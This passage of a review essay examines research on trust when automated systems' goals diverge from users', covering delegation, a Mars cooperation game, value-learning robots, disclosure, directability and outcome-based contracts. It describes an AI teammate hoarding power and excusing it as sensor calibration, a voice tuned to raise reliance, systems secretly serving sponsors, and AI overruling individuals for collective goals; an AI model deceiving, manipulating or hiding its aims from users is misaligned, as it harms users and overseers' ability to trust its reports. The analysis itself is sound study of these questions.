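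Taking away the driver's control made a bigger difference than changing the goals. A system that only told the driver when to brake scored 4.78, one that braked and explained why scored 4.10, and one that braked without explanation scored 3.65. The gap between the first and last is more than twice the gap between shared and unshared goals. However, each participant compared all three levels of automation and saw only one kind of goal, which probably made the differences in automation stand out more.

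Participants in this experiment did not drive. They saw the system's ranking next to the one they had just written down, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. They may also have taken "trustworthy" to mean "suits me". A driver who prefers comfort has good reason to reject a system built for speed, even if she trusts it completely to be fast. On a real road, she would also have to work out the system's priorities from the way it drove.

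### Handing over a decision

People can rate a system as untrustworthy and still use it. Jessica Lee's 2024 master's thesis, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, therefore looked at whether people would let a collaborator decide for them.

Lee's 132 participants imagined that they were doctors who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had 1 to 5 points each for profit, relationship with the clinic, and severity of illness. Participants had two goals, to collect as many points as possible and to finish with at least 10 more relationship points than profit points. For every point short of that target, the clinic would lose 10 percent of its clients, and Lee reduced the participant's score by the same percentage.

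After choosing their patients, participants were introduced to a fictional collaborator, described as either a person or automation. They saw the point totals of its selection, but not which patients it had picked, and could accept its selection or keep their own. Aligned collaborators met the target for relationship points. Misaligned ones had the same overall total but prioritized the wrong kind of points and missed the target.

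Of the 66 participants with an aligned collaborator, 39 accepted its selection, while none of the 66 with a misaligned collaborator did. The scoring rule could have produced this result without any distrust. The best possible score was 153, and a misaligned collaborator would have earned 137.7 if it fell short of the target by one point and 76.5 if it fell short by five. Even participants who gave up some points by putting the sickest patients first averaged about 146. Someone who thought well of the collaborator's intentions and wanted a good score would therefore also have refused its selection.

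Lee's experiment shows that people notice when advice breaks a rule they are trying to follow. They could also notice this if a collaborator shared their goals but had made a mistake. A fairer test would offer people two selections with the same final score but different priorities.

Lee's interviews contain better evidence about goals. Forty-two participants had adopted their own goals, and 38 of them put severity first, several because they saw the task as a moral one. All 38 kept their own selection. Since Lee assigned collaborators at random, about half of the 38 probably had an "aligned" collaborator, which would account for most of the 27 refusals in the aligned group. That collaborator was aligned with the experimenter's instructions but not with what these participants wanted. However, they gave their reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made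 for other reasons.

The aligned human received 24 of the 39 acceptances and the aligned automation 15. Lee found no significant difference (p = 0.15), but her test left out the people who refused. If each group had 33 members, including them gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is only a hint, since nobody planned the comparison that way, but the interviews also suggest a difference. Some participants accepted the human's selection to spare the collaborator's feelings, and some considered the collaborator's chances of promotion. These reasons have little to do with how well a colleague performs or whether she shares one's goals.

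### Failures of performance and failures of purpose

Li used her simulated space mission, a game about exploring Mars, to compare how people respond to a machine that does its job badly and to one that does it well but for somebody else. Her results cover 180 people, whom she recruited online and paid partly according to how well they did.

Each round has two stages. The player and an AI teammate both start with 10 units of power. In the first stage, the player decides how many units to give the AI teammate, which can double them. In the second, each side divides its power between its own rover and a team rover. If the two sides together have put 200 units into the team rover by the end of the game, they share the proceeds equally. Otherwise, they lose what they put in.

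The AI teammate behaved perfectly for five rounds, failed in two of the next five, and behaved perfectly for the last five. For half the participants it failed at performance, by not doubling the power it received. For the other half it failed at purpose, by putting only 60 percent of its power into the team rover and keeping the rest for its own rover. After each failure it either carried on without comment, apologised and explained the failure, or apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Each combination of failure and response had 30 participants, who rated their trust after every five rounds on a scale up to 7.

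| Type of failure | Message | Trust before | Trust during failures | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | None | 5.99 | 5.97 | 6.13 |
| Performance | Apology and explanation | 5.73 | 5.49 | 5.75 |
| Performance | Apology and promise | 6.16 | 5.85 | 5.93 |
| Purpose | None | 5.88 | 5.28 | 5.66 |
| Purpose | Apology and explanation | 6.00 | 5.70 | 5.92 |
| Purpose | Apology and promise | 5.96 | 5.25 | 5.72 |

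Without an apology, failures of purpose lowered trust by 0.60 points and failures of performance lowered it by 0.02. The difference estimated with Li's statistical model was 0.59 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.92). Trust also recovered more slowly after failures of purpose. In the last five rounds, the change from the starting level was still 0.36 points worse than after failures of performance.

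One could object that the failures of purpose simply deprive the team rover of more units. Suppose the player gives the AI teammate 5 units. Normally the teammate doubles them to 10, adds its own 10 and puts all 20 into the team rover. If the doubling fails, it can put in only 15, which is 5 fewer. If it instead keeps 40 percent of the 20 units, the team rover gets 8 fewer.

| Units the player gives | Team rover's loss when doubling fails | Team rover's loss when the AI teammate keeps 40% |
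|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |

The failure of purpose loses the team more than the performance failure, whatever the player gives. Li acknowledges that she did not make the losses equal and suggests that future studies measure them. The difference in losses may not explain everything, because a player who gave all 10 units lost nearly as much from one failure as from the other. But the performance failure hardly changed trust, so the experiment compares a failure that bothered people with one they barely minded. We can't tell from this whether a selfish teammate would lose more trust than one that made a serious mistake.

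The failure of purpose also lowered ratings of the AI teammate's performance by 0.68 points more than the other failure did, and ratings of its purpose by 0.49 points more. Li concludes that people carried their disappointment over from purpose to performance. However, her four performance items were "consistent", "dependable", "predictable" and "reliable", and a teammate that gives everything for five rounds and then suddenly holds back is none of these, whatever its motives.

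### Apologies, explanations and promises

The apology with an explanation seems to have worked best after a failure of purpose, when trust fell by 0.30 points with it and by 0.60 without it. After failures of performance, trust fell by 0.24 points when the AI teammate apologised and explained, but by only 0.02 when it said nothing. Apologising may have drawn attention to a fault that players would have ignored. Li reports an effect of 0.53, but only the 0.30-point benefit after failures of purpose is repair. The reported figure also includes the 0.22 points of extra trust lost when the teammate apologised after failures of performance.

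The wording of the explanation matters too. After keeping power for its own rover, the AI teammate said that its sensors needed the power for calibration, which makes a selfish act sound like a technical necessity. Players who believed it had less reason to think that the AI teammate's goal differed from theirs, so they may have forgiven a failure of performance instead of a failure of purpose. An owner whose system worked against its users could give the same explanation.

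Li goes too far in calling people's view of the AI teammate's intentions unrepairable because the explanation had no significant effect on the purpose ratings. The estimated effect was still 0.40 points, and with 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

Promises did worse, and Li finds that they damaged trust in the long run. The AI teammate promised after its first failure that it wouldn't happen again, but it failed again three rounds later. In her figures, the damage follows failures of performance, where trust finished 0.23 points below its starting level with a promise and 0.14 points above it without one. After failures of purpose, trust finished at about the same level with or without a promise. The experiment tested only a broken promise, so designers can't use it to predict the effect of a promise the system keeps.

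Earlier studies of trust repair had mixed results. Li cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, promises, explanations and denials all failed to restore people's opinion of a robot's trustworthiness after three failures. The AI teammate in Li's own study failed only twice and combined two kinds of message. Li also cites Perkins and colleagues, who found that an apology repaired general trust after a failure of purpose in a search-and-rescue scenario.

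Tone of voice may also help. In a second experiment with 120 people, Li gave the AI teammate a voice with the acoustic features she had found in people who trusted their partner. Players who heard this voice gave the teammate more power as the game went on. They learned nothing from the voice about how the teammate would use that power, so a company could presumably increase reliance with such a voice without changing its system's goals or improving the system's performance.

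### A formula for trust that includes goals

Lee and Moray's formula for trust in the juice plant had no term for the controller's purpose. In the reconnaissance task, where a program recommends whether to send in an armoured robot, Bhat and colleagues use a rule that accounts for the person's own goals. After each site, the recommendation counts as a success if the recommended action gave the person at least as good a result as the alternative would have, judged by her own weights for health and time, and as a failure otherwise.

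Two running totals, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, keep the record of successes and failures:

$$\alpha_i=\alpha_{i-1}+P_i\,v^s,\qquad \beta_i=\beta_{i-1}+(1-P_i)\,v^f$$

Here $P_i$ is 1 if the recommendation at site $i$ was a success and 0 if it was a failure. $v^s$ and $v^f$ set how strongly this person responds to a success and to a failure, respectively. Her trust follows a beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

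Suppose a person starts with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 4$, so her average trust is 0.60. Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each failure adds 2 to $\beta$. One good recommendation raises her trust to 7/11, or 0.64, while one bad one lowers it to 6/12, or 0.50. If she instead starts with ten good recommendations, her trust rises to 0.80, and a bad one then lowers it only to 0.73. Early failures therefore lower trust more than later ones, and people who weigh failures heavily are slow to recover.

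The same advice can count as a success for one person and a failure for another. Suppose a program always recommends going in without the armoured robot. Someone who puts a weight of 0.30 on health would rather risk an injury than wait, so for her the advice is right even when there is a threat. Someone with a weight of 0.70 counts it as right only at sites without a threat. If successes and failures count equally, her trust drifts towards 0.7 on a mission where 3 sites in 10 have a threat and towards 0.3 where 7 in 10 do, because those are the proportions of recommendations she counts as right.

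Bhat and colleagues found roughly this when they simulated missions at the same two levels of risk. Trust could end up very low when a cautious person had a bold program or a bold person had a cautious one, and the damage was greater when threats were common. On low-risk missions, trust often stayed high even when the weights were far apart. A program that learned and adopted the person's weight kept her trust at both levels of risk.

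They conclude that trust requires matching values only when the risk is high. In the simulation, this follows largely from the rule, which defines trust by whether the advice suits the person. A real person might lose trust on learning that a program gives little weight to her safety, even if every site so far had been empty. The rule cannot represent this because it changes trust only after she has seen a result. The rule also explains why a company's misaligned system could keep its users' trust for years, as long as situations in which the goals conflict are rare.

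### Programs that learn what a person wants

To test the simulation with real people, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with a video-game version of the task, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. University of Michigan students searched 40 sites on each mission, decided whether to use the armoured robot at each site, and used a slider to rate their trust in the recommendations. They lost 5 points of health if they met a gunman unprotected, and about 15 seconds each time they sent the robot.

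Every participant completed three missions with three different programs, without knowing which was which. The first assumed that the participant shared its weights. The second learned the participant's weights and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned her weights and adopted them.

The two experiments differed in the programs' starting estimates of what people wanted. In the first, with 30 students, the programs began with a good estimate taken from earlier participants of the same kind. In the second, with 24 students, they began with no information and treated every weight as equally likely.

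| | Program keeps its own weights | Program learns the person's weights but keeps its own | Program adopts the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, good starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no starting estimate | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40), good starting estimate | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40), no starting estimate | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

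Adopting the person's weights made a large difference to trust when the program started with no estimate, but no difference when it started with a good one. In the second experiment, participants also reported less frustration with the adaptive program. Learning someone's weights without acting on them had almost no benefit, probably because participants could see only the recommendations.

The students shared a preference for health over time, so an average taken from their peers suited most of them. A mixed group of soldiers, or of patients choosing between treatments, would probably fit an average less well and gain more from a program that adapts. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison between them needs some caution.

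A more serious difficulty is that a program with the wrong weights may look incompetent. Participants didn't know its weights, and the slider appeared next to a reminder of the threat level, the recommendation and what they had found inside. Someone who followed advice to go in and met a gunman might conclude that the program was bad at estimating danger, when it had estimated the danger correctly but gave it less weight than she did. Low trust in the program that kept its own weights could be distrust of its goals, its skill or both. To separate them, researchers would have to tell some participants what each program's goals were.

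Bhat and colleagues' *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* presents the simulation and a user study that supports it. That study is the second experiment again, with the same 24 students and averages, so the two papers together provide only one positive result.

### Matching a driving style

Evidence from cars is similar. Bhat and colleagues report that, in *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences* (Natarajan, Akash and Misu, 2022), people trusted automated vehicles more when the vehicles continuously adapted their driving to suit them.

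How people drive can be a misleading guide to how they want an automated car to drive. The simulator study *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) found that people preferred a more defensive style than their own. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that only some people preferred a style like their own, while most favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic. Participants also had trouble telling the styles apart. They may want a car to drive the way they believe they drive, whether or not they actually drive that way.

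Trust may also affect preferences. Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, report that trust is important in determining which style people prefer and when they take over from the car. A nervous passenger may want the car to leave long gaps at first, but stop caring about them after a month without incident. If trust does change preferences, a researcher who found that trust was high where the car's style matched the passenger's preference couldn't be sure which had come first. Lee, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, see promise in cars that adapt their behaviour to the driver's trust from one event to the next, though such a car would be adjusting to a preference that its own driving had helped to create.

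### Robots with stated intentions

A designer can also tell people what a machine is for. In Lyons and colleagues' *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot guarding an entrance, where it checked three visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. The researchers varied whether the robot was reliable and what participants read about its intentions towards people.

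The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy participants thought it was and whether they would be willing to make themselves vulnerable to it. Its stated intentions affected only how trustworthy they thought it was. This fits Lee and See's view that purpose is one basis of trust, but it suggests that thinking well of a machine's purpose may not be enough to make people accept the risk from its weapon.

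*The role of decision authority and stated social intent*, a study of 340 people recruited online, found that participants trusted a security robot more when they read that its intent was benevolent than when they read that it was protecting itself. The intent seemed to matter most when the robot had some discretion over its actions. This makes sense, because when a robot must follow fixed orders, people can learn little from its intent that they couldn't learn from the orders.

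Participants in both experiments judged a description of a robot. They could not check whether its programming matched the description, and they were in no danger. Their answers show that people care what a machine is for when someone tells them. They also show that an owner could gain some trust just by changing a few sentences of the description, as the experimenters did.

### Partners labelled as AI

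Two recent experiments had people play mixed-motive games and varied what the players believed about their partner. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants decided how much to contribute to a group in which one member was labelled as either an AI system or a human. They saw only anonymous group totals. Participants rated their teammates about equally fair and trustworthy under either label, though they felt slightly less pressure to conform under the AI label. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation better than the label did.

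*When Trust Collides* (2025) found a different result using the prisoner's dilemma with agents based on large language models. People's willingness to cooperate, and to restore trust after it broke down, varied with what they believed about the agent and with their own gender. The results may differ partly because a prisoner's dilemma has only one partner to blame or reward, whereas someone who sees only a group total can't punish the AI system without also punishing everybody else.

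These experiments test how people respond to the kind of partner they think they have. The partner's goal may be the same under both labels, so a difference in responses shows prejudice or expectation and is little evidence about the effects of misalignment. In the group experiment, people who reported more trust also contributed more, especially with the AI system. But they answered the trust questions after the game, so people who had contributed generously might have called their teammates trustworthy to make sense of what they had done.

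### Trust, reliance, cooperation and performance

A machine's goals can affect people's stated trust in it without affecting how much they rely on it, or vice versa. With a good starting estimate, the students in Michigan trusted all three programs about equally and followed about 36 of 40 recommendations from each, but they rated their intention to rely on the adaptive program at 3.70 out of 7, compared with 4.34 for the program that kept its own weights (p = 0.012). Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive program harder to predict.

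Counting how often people follow advice also overstates reliance, because they may have intended to do the same thing anyway. The model in both of the Michigan papers makes this explicit. If $t$ is a person's trust and $q$ is the chance that she would choose the recommended action by herself, the chance that she follows the recommendation is

$$t+(1-t)\,q$$

At the same trust level of 0.60, a person follows advice 92 percent of the time when she would probably have chosen that action anyway ($q = 0.8$), and 68 percent of the time when she would probably have rejected it ($q = 0.2$). In the second Michigan experiment, participants followed about seven more recommendations per mission from the adaptive program, and some of that increase must come from the program recommending what they were about to do.

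In Li's game, changes in players' cooperation did not match changes in their trust. When the AI teammate failed to double the power and said nothing, players' trust stayed almost the same, but the share of power they put into the team rover fell by 1.37 points on a 10-point scale. When it kept power for itself and said nothing, players trusted it less and expected it to contribute less, but put in slightly more than before (0.36 points).

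Li attributes this to the team rover's double payoff, which made it sensible for players to make up for what the AI teammate held back. The shortfall was small, though. A player who gave the AI teammate 5 units every round could have left it to reach the target of 200 alone, and its two selfish rounds would have delayed this only from the tenth round to the eleventh. Players may not have worked this out, or may have wanted to be safe. Either way, their cooperation reflected the game's payoffs more than their opinion of their partner, and Li expects that they might have stopped cooperating if the bonus had been smaller. However, players who had heard the promise that was later broken did cut their contributions, by about 1 point, after failures of purpose.

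Effects on performance are harder to find. In the second Michigan experiment, the adaptive program raised trust by half, but the team's results did not improve significantly. Participants could already see the threat level and usually made good decisions whatever the program recommended. They felt that they had performed better, but the program had also learned their preferences and matched its recommendations to them.

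In the triage task, 44 of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator finished with the best possible selection, compared with 8 of the 66 with a misaligned one. But 10 people in the first group and 8 in the second had already found that selection on their own. Misaligned collaborators never offered the best selection, so nearly all of the difference comes from participants who accepted it from an aligned one.

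Jessica Lee scored all participants on one scale, so "best" in her task means best by the experimenter's points. Bhat and Shi's team instead scored each mission using weights the participant had chosen beforehand. On Lee's scale, the 38 participants who put severity first lost an average of 7 points. They had meant to treat the sickest patients, and the score doesn't measure how well they did that.

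## Designing for goals that may diverge

The participants who wanted to treat the sickest patients first could accept or reject the automated collaborator's selection, but they couldn't tell it what they wanted. A designer could have shown them the collaborator's priorities, let them change those priorities, or had the collaborator learn theirs from the patients they picked. Which of these would help depends on why the goals differ.

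### Disclosure

Disclosure means telling people what a system optimises and for whom. The navigation assistant could show beside its route: "7 minutes slower than the fastest road. A business on this route pays us." A driver who reads this would not have to guess whether the map is old, the ring road is blocked or somebody has paid for the detour.

Once the sponsor is disclosed, the driver knows why she is losing seven minutes, but the assistant's owner still earns money by sending her the long way round. The notice helps her only if she can choose the other road or another assistant. If every assistant on the market takes money from shops, she will know the reason for the delay but will not be able to avoid it by switching assistants.

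A disclosure can also be true but useless, like "we optimise journeys for network efficiency". The National Academies committee notes that a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes, and that transparency means different things to different people. A regulator may want to know the weight assigned to every road, while a driver wants to know how many minutes she will lose. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee warn that too much information can make people tired of making decisions, so they leave them to the machine.

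Showing users a comparison would help them more than a general statement that a conflict of interest exists. A traveller who sees the word "sponsored" beside a flight learns that there is a conflict, but if she also sees the price of the cheapest similar flight, she can tell how much extra the sponsored one would cost her. If the company earns commission, it has a reason not to calculate that price honestly, so somebody outside the company would need to check it.

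### Letting people change the goal

The committee argues that transparency needs to go together with directability, which Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw define as "one's ability to influence the behavior of others" and openness to their influence in return. They study interdependence, in which what each party can do depends on the other. People and robots that work together need to observe, predict and influence each other. A screen that explains a decision lets people observe the system and perhaps predict some of its behavior, but not influence it.

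Sometimes being able to influence a teammate matters more than getting an explanation from it. The committee mentions teams of people and animals, which manage without a shared way of communicating. A shepherd can whistle to send her dog left even though the dog can't explain its reasoning.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a "directability dashboard" for a satellite that inspects other spacecraft. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposes each movement. A second program checks the proposal against limits, such as a minimum distance from the other craft, and alters any movement that would break one. The operator can drag the limits into order of priority, change their values or switch them off, and can also send commands that override the network.

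The operator has less control over the network's goals. The team had hoped to let operators change the weights on different mission goals during a flight, but the technique wasn't mature enough for the interface. Instead, the operator chooses among networks trained in advance, such as one that might save fuel or one that works more aggressively. The published screens are mock-ups, and the team left studies with operators for later, so the dashboard's effect on trust is unknown.

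Setting a limit also differs from changing a goal. Hobbs and colleagues found that a network trained alongside the safety program could come to depend on it for rescue from risky positions, unless training penalised each rescue. Without the penalty, training gave the network little incentive to stay away from the limits.

A social media company could build a similar dashboard for its feed. A user might rank news from friends above amusement, block a topic, or stop the feed after half an hour. In the earlier scoring example, lowering the weight on replies from 10 to 1 would rank her friend's holiday photo above the insult aimed at a politician. But if she could only set a half-hour limit, the company could still fill that time with its most gripping videos. The company would also decide which controls to offer. If none of them affected advertising, she could change the goals she set for the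 feed but not the company's own goals.

Her own wishes may also conflict, as when she sets the limit at breakfast and removes it at midnight. A designer could make her wait until the next morning before she can loosen the limit. This delay favours what she wants on reflection, so she should have the chance to agree to it beforehand.

Directability resolves a conflict by letting one person decide, so it is a poor method when somebody else bears the consequences. A passenger in an automated taxi can reasonably choose between a smooth ride and a quick one, but she shouldn't be able to adjust how much priority the car gives to pedestrians' safety.

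### Adapting without being told

Dashboards require people to notice a problem and fix it. Responsivity shifts some of that work to the machine, which has to adapt to the person and the situation. Chiou and Lee propose five criteria for judging responsivity. The machine should have the resources for its task, warn people when it lacks them, anticipate people's needs, make the division of work clear, and notice when circumstances change.

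Under the remaining criterion, prioritisation, a responsive machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the goals of the person working with it when the two conflict. This goes against what many users would expect. The machine might also report how sure it is that it is serving the shared goal. A squadron leader's AI system could therefore count as highly responsive by this standard even when it declined to do what she wanted.

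The criteria are a first draft. Chiou and Lee's team derived them from its own list of 15 known issues. The team was still checking the criteria against published research and planned to test them with people afterward.

### Learning what a person wants

People often can't describe their goals precisely enough to enter them into a system. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's behavior. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, calculated from the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function, so the robot must learn what the person wants in order to do well.

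Bhat and colleagues summarise the argument that showing a robot how one would do a task alone is not the best way to teach it. In an invented example, a baker values each cake at 11 points and each pie at 9. She bakes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot bakes either 10 of one kind or 6 of each. If she thought only of her own baking, she would make two cakes, worth 22 points. The robot would probably infer that she mainly wants cakes and make 10, worth 110. If she makes one of each, worth 20, a robot that knows she is teaching can infer that she likes them about equally and make 6 of each, worth 120. The total is then 140 points instead of 132.

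This method allows for a robot that doesn't know the person's goal, but not for one whose goal conflicts with hers. The designers give the robot no reward except hers, so the two share a goal by design. A company that earns commission would have to give it up before its system fitted the model. The model also includes only one person. If the baker's upstairs neighbour wants the ovens off by ten, the robot has no instructions for weighing his sleep against her cakes, and somebody has to choose the weights.

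### One update, step by step

Bhat and colleagues use a related method in the reconnaissance task, where the person and the program start with separate reward functions. The program assigns a probability to each weight that the person might put on her health. This set of probabilities is its belief, $b(w)$. Each time she follows or rejects a recommendation, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w)\propto \Pr(\text{her choice}\mid w)\;b_{\text{old}}(w)$$

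The program multiplies the probability of each weight by the chance that a person with that weight would make the choice she made. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

To find that chance, the program uses the model of reliance from the previous section, in which a person with trust $t$ follows a recommendation with probability $t+(1-t)q$. She therefore rejects it with probability $(1-t)(1-q)$. Her chance of choosing the recommended action by herself, $q$, depends on the expected losses from that action, $L_a$, and from the alternative, $L_b$:

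$$q=\frac{e^{-L_a}}{e^{-L_a}+e^{-L_b}}$$

She is therefore likely to choose the action with the smaller loss, but not certain to.

Suppose only two weights are possible, 0.50 and 0.80, and the program assigns them equal probability. Its estimate is the average, 0.65. The probability of a threat is 0.5, and her trust is 0.60. At a weight of 0.65, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 3.25 and using the armoured robot has a loss of 3.5, so the program recommends going in.

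| | If her weight is 0.50 | If her weight is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from going in unprotected | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Loss from using the armoured robot | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Chance that she would go in by her own choice ($q$) | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Chance that she rejects the recommendation | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Belief before her choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief if she rejects the recommendation | 0.08 | 0.92 |
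| Belief if she follows it | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If she uses the armoured robot, the estimate rises from 0.65 to 0.78, and a program that adopts her weight will recommend the armoured robot the next time the threat level is the same. If she instead follows the recommendation, the estimate falls only to 0.62, because she may have followed it out of trust.

If trust is 0.90, following the advice would lower the estimate only to 0.64. Someone who readily trusts a program that has the wrong goal therefore gives it very little evidence that the goal is wrong.

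The update also depends on the program's model of how she chooses. If she used the armoured robot because she thought the threat reading was faulty, the program would still raise its estimate of how much she cares about her health. A system can also learn a person's goal without serving it. One of the programs in the Michigan experiments learned each student's weights but kept its own. A navigation company could do the same to work out how long a detour each driver will tolerate.

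Bhat and colleagues also doubt that complete matching is always wise. They warn that copying an extremely cautious person's weights may reduce both performance and trust. They suggest looking for a compromise between the person's weights and the program's, but they didn't test one.

People's priorities can also shift during a task. In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider (2020) used an algorithm to estimate how people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft ranked their goals for how to do the work. For example, two operators may both want to photograph a bridge, but one cares most about staying hidden and the other about finishing quickly. Schneider considered the algorithm's accuracy acceptable by rule of thumb.

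He criticises older "associate systems", which infer an operator's goals and act on them, because their reasoning is largely hidden. When the system infers the wrong goals, the operator has difficulty correcting it. If the program displayed its guess at her goals ("staying hidden first, speed second"), she could at least see what to correct.

### Negotiating terms

Showing a guess and accepting a correction is a simple form of negotiation. The satellite interface includes another, in which the operator enters a preference, such as saving time or fuel, and sees several possible plans with their predicted paths. She can choose one or substitute her own. This suits a person who discovers what she wants by comparing options, though she may overlook a good plan that the software never offered.

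When the parties' interests conflict, they need terms as well as options. The two hospitals from the lending example could agree that a hospital that keeps its nurse while the other lends must pay compensation worth 3 extra patients. The hospital that keeps its nurse then gets 2 instead of 5, and the one that lends gets 3 instead of 0. Lending now brings a hospital 3 whatever the other does, while keeping brings 2 if the other lends and 1 if it keeps. Each hospital therefore does better by lending, even if it doesn't care about the other's patients.

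The agreement works only if each side can tell whether the other had a nurse to spare, and if someone enforces it. A hospital that rarely needs to borrow nurses can hold out for better terms, so a negotiated goal may reflect bargaining power more than fairness.

### Paying for results

Economists use the term moral hazard for the temptation to cut corners when the person paying can't see how much effort goes into the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, apply the idea to AI companies. A company that charges by the amount of text its system produces has a reason to make answers long, while one that charges a fixed subscription has a reason to spend little on producing them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose contracts that pay for results.

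Suppose a company sells summaries of medical records. It can use a cheap model for 2 cents a summary or a strong one for 10 cents, and the customer can't see which it used. The strong model's summaries are good 90 percent of the time and the cheap model's 50 percent. If the customer pays a flat fee per summary, the company makes 8 cents more on each one by using the cheap model. If the customer pays only for good summaries, the strong model is more profitable once the price exceeds 20 cents, because the 40-point higher chance of being paid is then worth more than the extra 8 cents the model costs.

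However, the customer has to recognise a good summary. If her check is right only 70 percent of the time, 66 percent of the strong model's summaries pass and 50 percent of the cheap model's do. The price must now exceed 50 cents to make the strong model worthwhile. Better checking would lower this minimum price but would also cost money.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment that reduced the cost of checking answers. An algorithm designed a contract to encourage the use of the best of three older OpenAI models. The contract paid 3 cents for long answers without checking them. A more expensive model checked short answers, which earned 47 cents if they compared well with its own. The customer's expected benefit was 14 percent higher than under the closest simpler contract. The calculation used each model's known success rates from an existing dataset, so it doesn't show how a real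 company would respond.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. They interpret this as a product using fewer resources to benefit its owner. But the changes were also meant to make answers faster, which many users want, so the episode is weak evidence about motives.

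Their theory assumes that AI agents, or the companies behind them, try to earn as much as possible after costs. They admit that this partly conflates agents with companies. The assumption is reasonable for a company, and contracts are well suited to a company that cuts quality to save money. They help less against a sponsor. If a driver offers 20 pence for the fastest route and a shop pays 50 pence for a detour, the driver will get the detour, and she can't tell unless she knows which route was fastest. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also expect that if a few companies dominate the market, only powerful customers will be able to negotiate such terms.

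Contracts can also overlook some of the people they affect. Amazon's guidance suggests paying a recruitment program for each successful hire. This rewards the program's owner for finding suitable people but gives the owner little reason to care about good applicants the program rejects.

### A voice that encourages reliance

In Li's second Mars experiment, the "high-trusting" voice increased reliance without changing the AI teammate's goal. Li altered a synthetic male voice to make "high-trusting" and "low-trusting" versions, which differed in pitch variation and in formants, the resonances that help give a voice its character.

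The players were in four groups of 30, one for each combination of voice and type of failure. In the five rounds that included its failures, the AI teammate apologised and explained itself in one of the two voices. Before and after those rounds, everyone heard the same neutral voice.

The voice had no significant overall effect on players' stated trust (p = 0.91), but it did affect how much power they gave the AI teammate, on a scale from 0 to 10. Between the first five rounds and the last five, that amount changed by 1.81 units less with the low-trusting voice than with the high-trusting one (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 3.30). Players therefore became more willing to rely on the teammate without reporting more trust in it.

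This evidence is modest because Li tested several outcomes and many combinations of conditions, some of which could differ by chance. The voice had no significant effect on how much players contributed to the team rover. Men trusted the low-trusting voice more, and six of the eight people in a pilot test preferred it, calling it "friendly" or "comfortable", so designers can't assume that one voice will suit everyone.

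The AI teammate followed the same rules whichever voice it used. Players who gave it more power at the end benefited, because it had gone back to doubling everything it received and sharing the result with the team. Li still urges caution about anything that undermines people's own judgement, even when the aim is beneficial.

### Trust that follows the goal

When goals may diverge, designers can aim for well-founded distrust as well as well-founded trust. The National Academies committee recommends studying distrust separately because it may be more than a low level of trust. In studies where highly reliable automation failed, people split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group. Averaging across the groups would hide this split and any good reasons the low-trust group had.

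A company could test its design by giving people two navigation assistants, one that always takes the fastest road and one that takes detours a sponsor pays for. Suppose people start with a trust of 0.6 in both. If a new display changes this to 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, it has helped people tell the two apart, although average trust has fallen. If a pleasant voice raises trust in both to 0.8, average trust has risen, but the sponsor benefits because people trust the second assistant more. A trial with only the first assistant would miss this difference, because the display and the voice both raise trust in it to 0.8.

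### The case for overruling individuals

Some systems may be valuable because they don't do what each person wants. Li argues that individuals have a limited view of large-scale and long-term effects, so an AI system that coordinates many people could achieve results that none of them would alone. In the earlier example of two roads into town, if every driver could tell the assistant to put her first, they would all return to the shorter road and the average trip would rise from 45 minutes back to 60. A program that learned and adopted each driver's goal would have the same effect.

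This is a good reason to limit individual control in such cases, but not to hide the goal. A soldier knows she has joined an organisation in which commanders set priorities, but a commuter who downloads a route assistant has made no such agreement. If the assistant's owner conceals the collective goal, the commuter can't object to it, ask for a fairer share of the fast road or vote against the council that wanted it.

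A city might not need to overrule anyone. Suppose it charges a toll on the shorter road equal to what drivers would pay to save 30 minutes, and divides the money equally among all 100 drivers. When half of them use each road, everyone receives a payment worth 15 minutes. A driver on the other road spends 60 minutes and gets that payment. A driver on the shorter road spends 30 minutes, pays a toll worth another 30 and gets the same payment. Both are as well off as with a free trip of 45 minutes, and neither gains by switching.

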